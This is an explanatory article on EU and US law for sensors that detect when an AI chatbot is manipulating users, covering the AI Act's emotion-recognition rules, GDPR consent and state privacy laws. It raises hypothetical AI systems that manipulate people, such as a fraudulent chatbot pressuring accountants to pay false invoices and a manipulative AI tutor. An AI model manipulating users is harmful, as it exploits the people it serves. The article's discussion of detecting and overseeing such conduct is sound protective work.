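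The ban has narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The think tank explains that the European Commission's guidance limits safety to protecting life and health. Preventing fraud doesn't count, so it would probably be illegal for a firm to have its accountants' watches raise an alarm when a fraudulent chatbot seems to be pressuring them into paying false invoices. General monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't count as medical. A school that wanted to protect pupils from a manipulative AI tutor would face the same ban.

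### Would a manipulation detector count as emotion recognition?

Outside work and education, the AI Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions *or intentions* from their biometric data. The ban at work and in education mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether inferring intentions there is also illegal.

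The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interprets the definition broadly. It counts heartbeats, eye tracking, keystrokes and click patterns as biometric data, even when the system isn't trying to identify anyone, but not the words a person types. One of its examples of emotion recognition is a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the result. Pain and fatigue fall outside the definition because they are physical states.

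The table applies these rules to possible detectors. The draft doesn't discuss manipulation detectors, so the answers are interpretations.

| Detector | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stress inferred from heart rate | Very likely | Closely resembles the mood-monitoring watch |
| Distrust inferred from typing rhythm | Probably | Keystrokes are biometric data, and the draft treats attitudes like emotions |
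| Distrust inferred from typed words | No | Typed words aren't biometric data |
| Record of whether the user looked at "Decline" | Probably not | It records where she looked without inferring how she felt |
| Tiredness inferred from eye closures | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Verdict of "manipulated" directly from heart rate | Arguable | Depends on whether the verdict implies an emotion |

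The last detector is the hardest to classify. Its maker could argue that being manipulated isn't an emotion, and that the intention to manipulate is the AI operator's, not the user's. But the program can't detect the operator's intention, only something happening in the user, such as fear or surprise. The European Commission also says that companies can't avoid the rules by relabelling emotions as attitudes, and it would probably be just as suspicious of the label "manipulated". A detector that used only the transcript would avoid the problem.

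The AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, but never systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as her health or behaviour. A detector that judges each user's state from her pulse seems to do this, so it is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

### What companies must disclose, and when

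Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally has had to inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission (2026) says in its July guidelines that the notice must come no later than the first exposure and must reach children too. The duty also covers systems that analyse data afterwards, so a company can't extract users' pulses from stored video without telling them. Some law enforcement uses are exempt.

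The notice would protect users' privacy but also forewarn them, so researchers would need to test detectors on people who had received it.

Most of the other duties haven't taken effect yet. The high-risk rules, which include requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to apply to emotion recognition from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by then.

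A privately run detector on the market by December 2027 would be exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changed significantly. Companies therefore have some reason to launch early, although the bans and the disclosure duty apply to early products too.

The same regulation lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. A company could use this provision to check whether its alarm works less well for people with darker skin or a heart condition.

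### Data protection and consent in the EU

The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, applies alongside the AI Act and gives extra protection to sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Heart rate used only to detect pressure may not count as biometric data of this kind, but it could still be health data, especially once a program infers stress or illness from it.

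Regulators haven't always applied the stricter category. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotions in recorded phone calls. The Hungarian data-protection authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, but still found violations and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

The think tank also sees an unresolved conflict between the two laws. The European Commission says that data doesn't have to identify anyone to count as biometric under the AI Act, but a recital in the Act says the term should be read in the light of the GDPR, whose definition covers only data that can identify someone. If courts preferred the GDPR's definition, detectors whose data couldn't identify people might fall outside the emotion recognition rules. The research on headset motion suggests that some data would meet even this narrower definition.

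To process health data, a company would usually need the user's explicit consent. The user must be free to refuse and able to withdraw later, so a company couldn't easily make the sensor a condition of using its chatbot. Consent must also be specific, so someone who agrees to an alarm for manipulation hasn't agreed to advertising based on their pulse, or to whatever better software might later infer from the same recording. Deleting raw data quickly limits the risk of such reuse, but it also prevents an investigator from rechecking an old alarm.

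The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need. The weak evidence for these detectors is therefore a legal problem, because it is hard to justify collecting pulse data if a transcript monitor would catch more manipulation. The European Commission notes that telling people about emotion recognition doesn't by itself make it lawful.

### The United States

American law has no single equivalent. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers healthcare providers and insurers, so it usually doesn't protect readings that a customer gives to a watch or chatbot company.

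The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from requiring or using lie-detector tests. The National Research Council says Congress passed it largely because of doubts about whether the polygraph worked for screening. The Act exempts government employers and lets private employers use polygraphs in some cases, such as testing security guards or investigating theft. It covers any similar device used to judge whether a person is honest. A manipulation detector would be used to judge how an AI is affecting a worker, not whether she is telling the truth, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. If her employer later used the readings to decide whether she had lied about being tricked, the Act might well apply.

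State laws cover more of these data, but unevenly. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before collecting certain biometric identifiers, and people can sue companies that don't for $1,000 or more. The list includes fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face or iris, but not heart rate. A company could break this law by mapping a user's face through a webcam to track her gaze without written permission, but not by measuring her pulse with a watch. Texas has a similar list but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

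Washington's My Health My Data Act fits bodily signals better. It covers vital signs, bodily functions and health conclusions that a company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for a service the customer requested. A manipulation alarm that a user turned on would be such a service, but the company would need her consent to use the readings for anything else.

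At least four states also protect data from the nervous system, and their definitions differ.

| State | Nervous system data covered |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral, if used to identify someone |
| California | Central and peripheral, but not if inferred from non-neural data |
| Connecticut | Central only |
| Montana | Central and peripheral, with an exception for some downstream physical effects |

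All four could apply to a headset that records brain activity, although Colorado's condition about identification might exclude some uses. It is less clear whether they cover skin conductance. Peripheral nerves control the sweat glands, but the electrodes measure the sweat rather than the nerves, so a court might decide that a wristband doesn't collect neural data.

### Should anyone monitor users' bodies for this?

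Adults already share their pulse with companies to sleep better or run faster, so it would be odd to forbid them from sharing it to protect themselves. A man who has lost his savings to a scam might gladly accept frequent false alarms, especially if the readings stayed on his phone. A short study is even easier to defend, because volunteers know what researchers will collect, the researchers can delete it on a fixed date, and everyone could benefit if the study finds that a model is a threat to people.

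The main objection is that monitoring users puts the burden of protection on them instead of the company. The company can stop its assistant from manipulating people, and it already has the assistant's instructions, training data and conversation logs. An auditor could inspect these records without collecting physiological data from users. If protection depended on a sensor, people who couldn't afford one or who valued their privacy would be unprotected. The company might also blame manipulated users for having turned the sensor off.

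Regulators require tests before a drug goes on sale, but they also collect reports of side effects afterwards, because some harms appear only in patients. An AI's effects on people can be just as hard to predict from its text. But patients and doctors usually report side effects after they appear, and manufacturers don't monitor every patient continuously. The reports add to the testing without replacing it. The equivalent for AI would be easy ways for users to report problems, together with volunteer studies.

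This argument is most difficult in high-risk settings. People who talk to a companion chatbot when they are lonely, or ask for advice about debt, may benefit most from a system that detects manipulation. But a leak would also harm them most, and they may feel least able to refuse when the service asks to measure their pulse. In these settings, an overseer could start by reviewing the chatbot's messages, which doesn't require users to consent to sensing.
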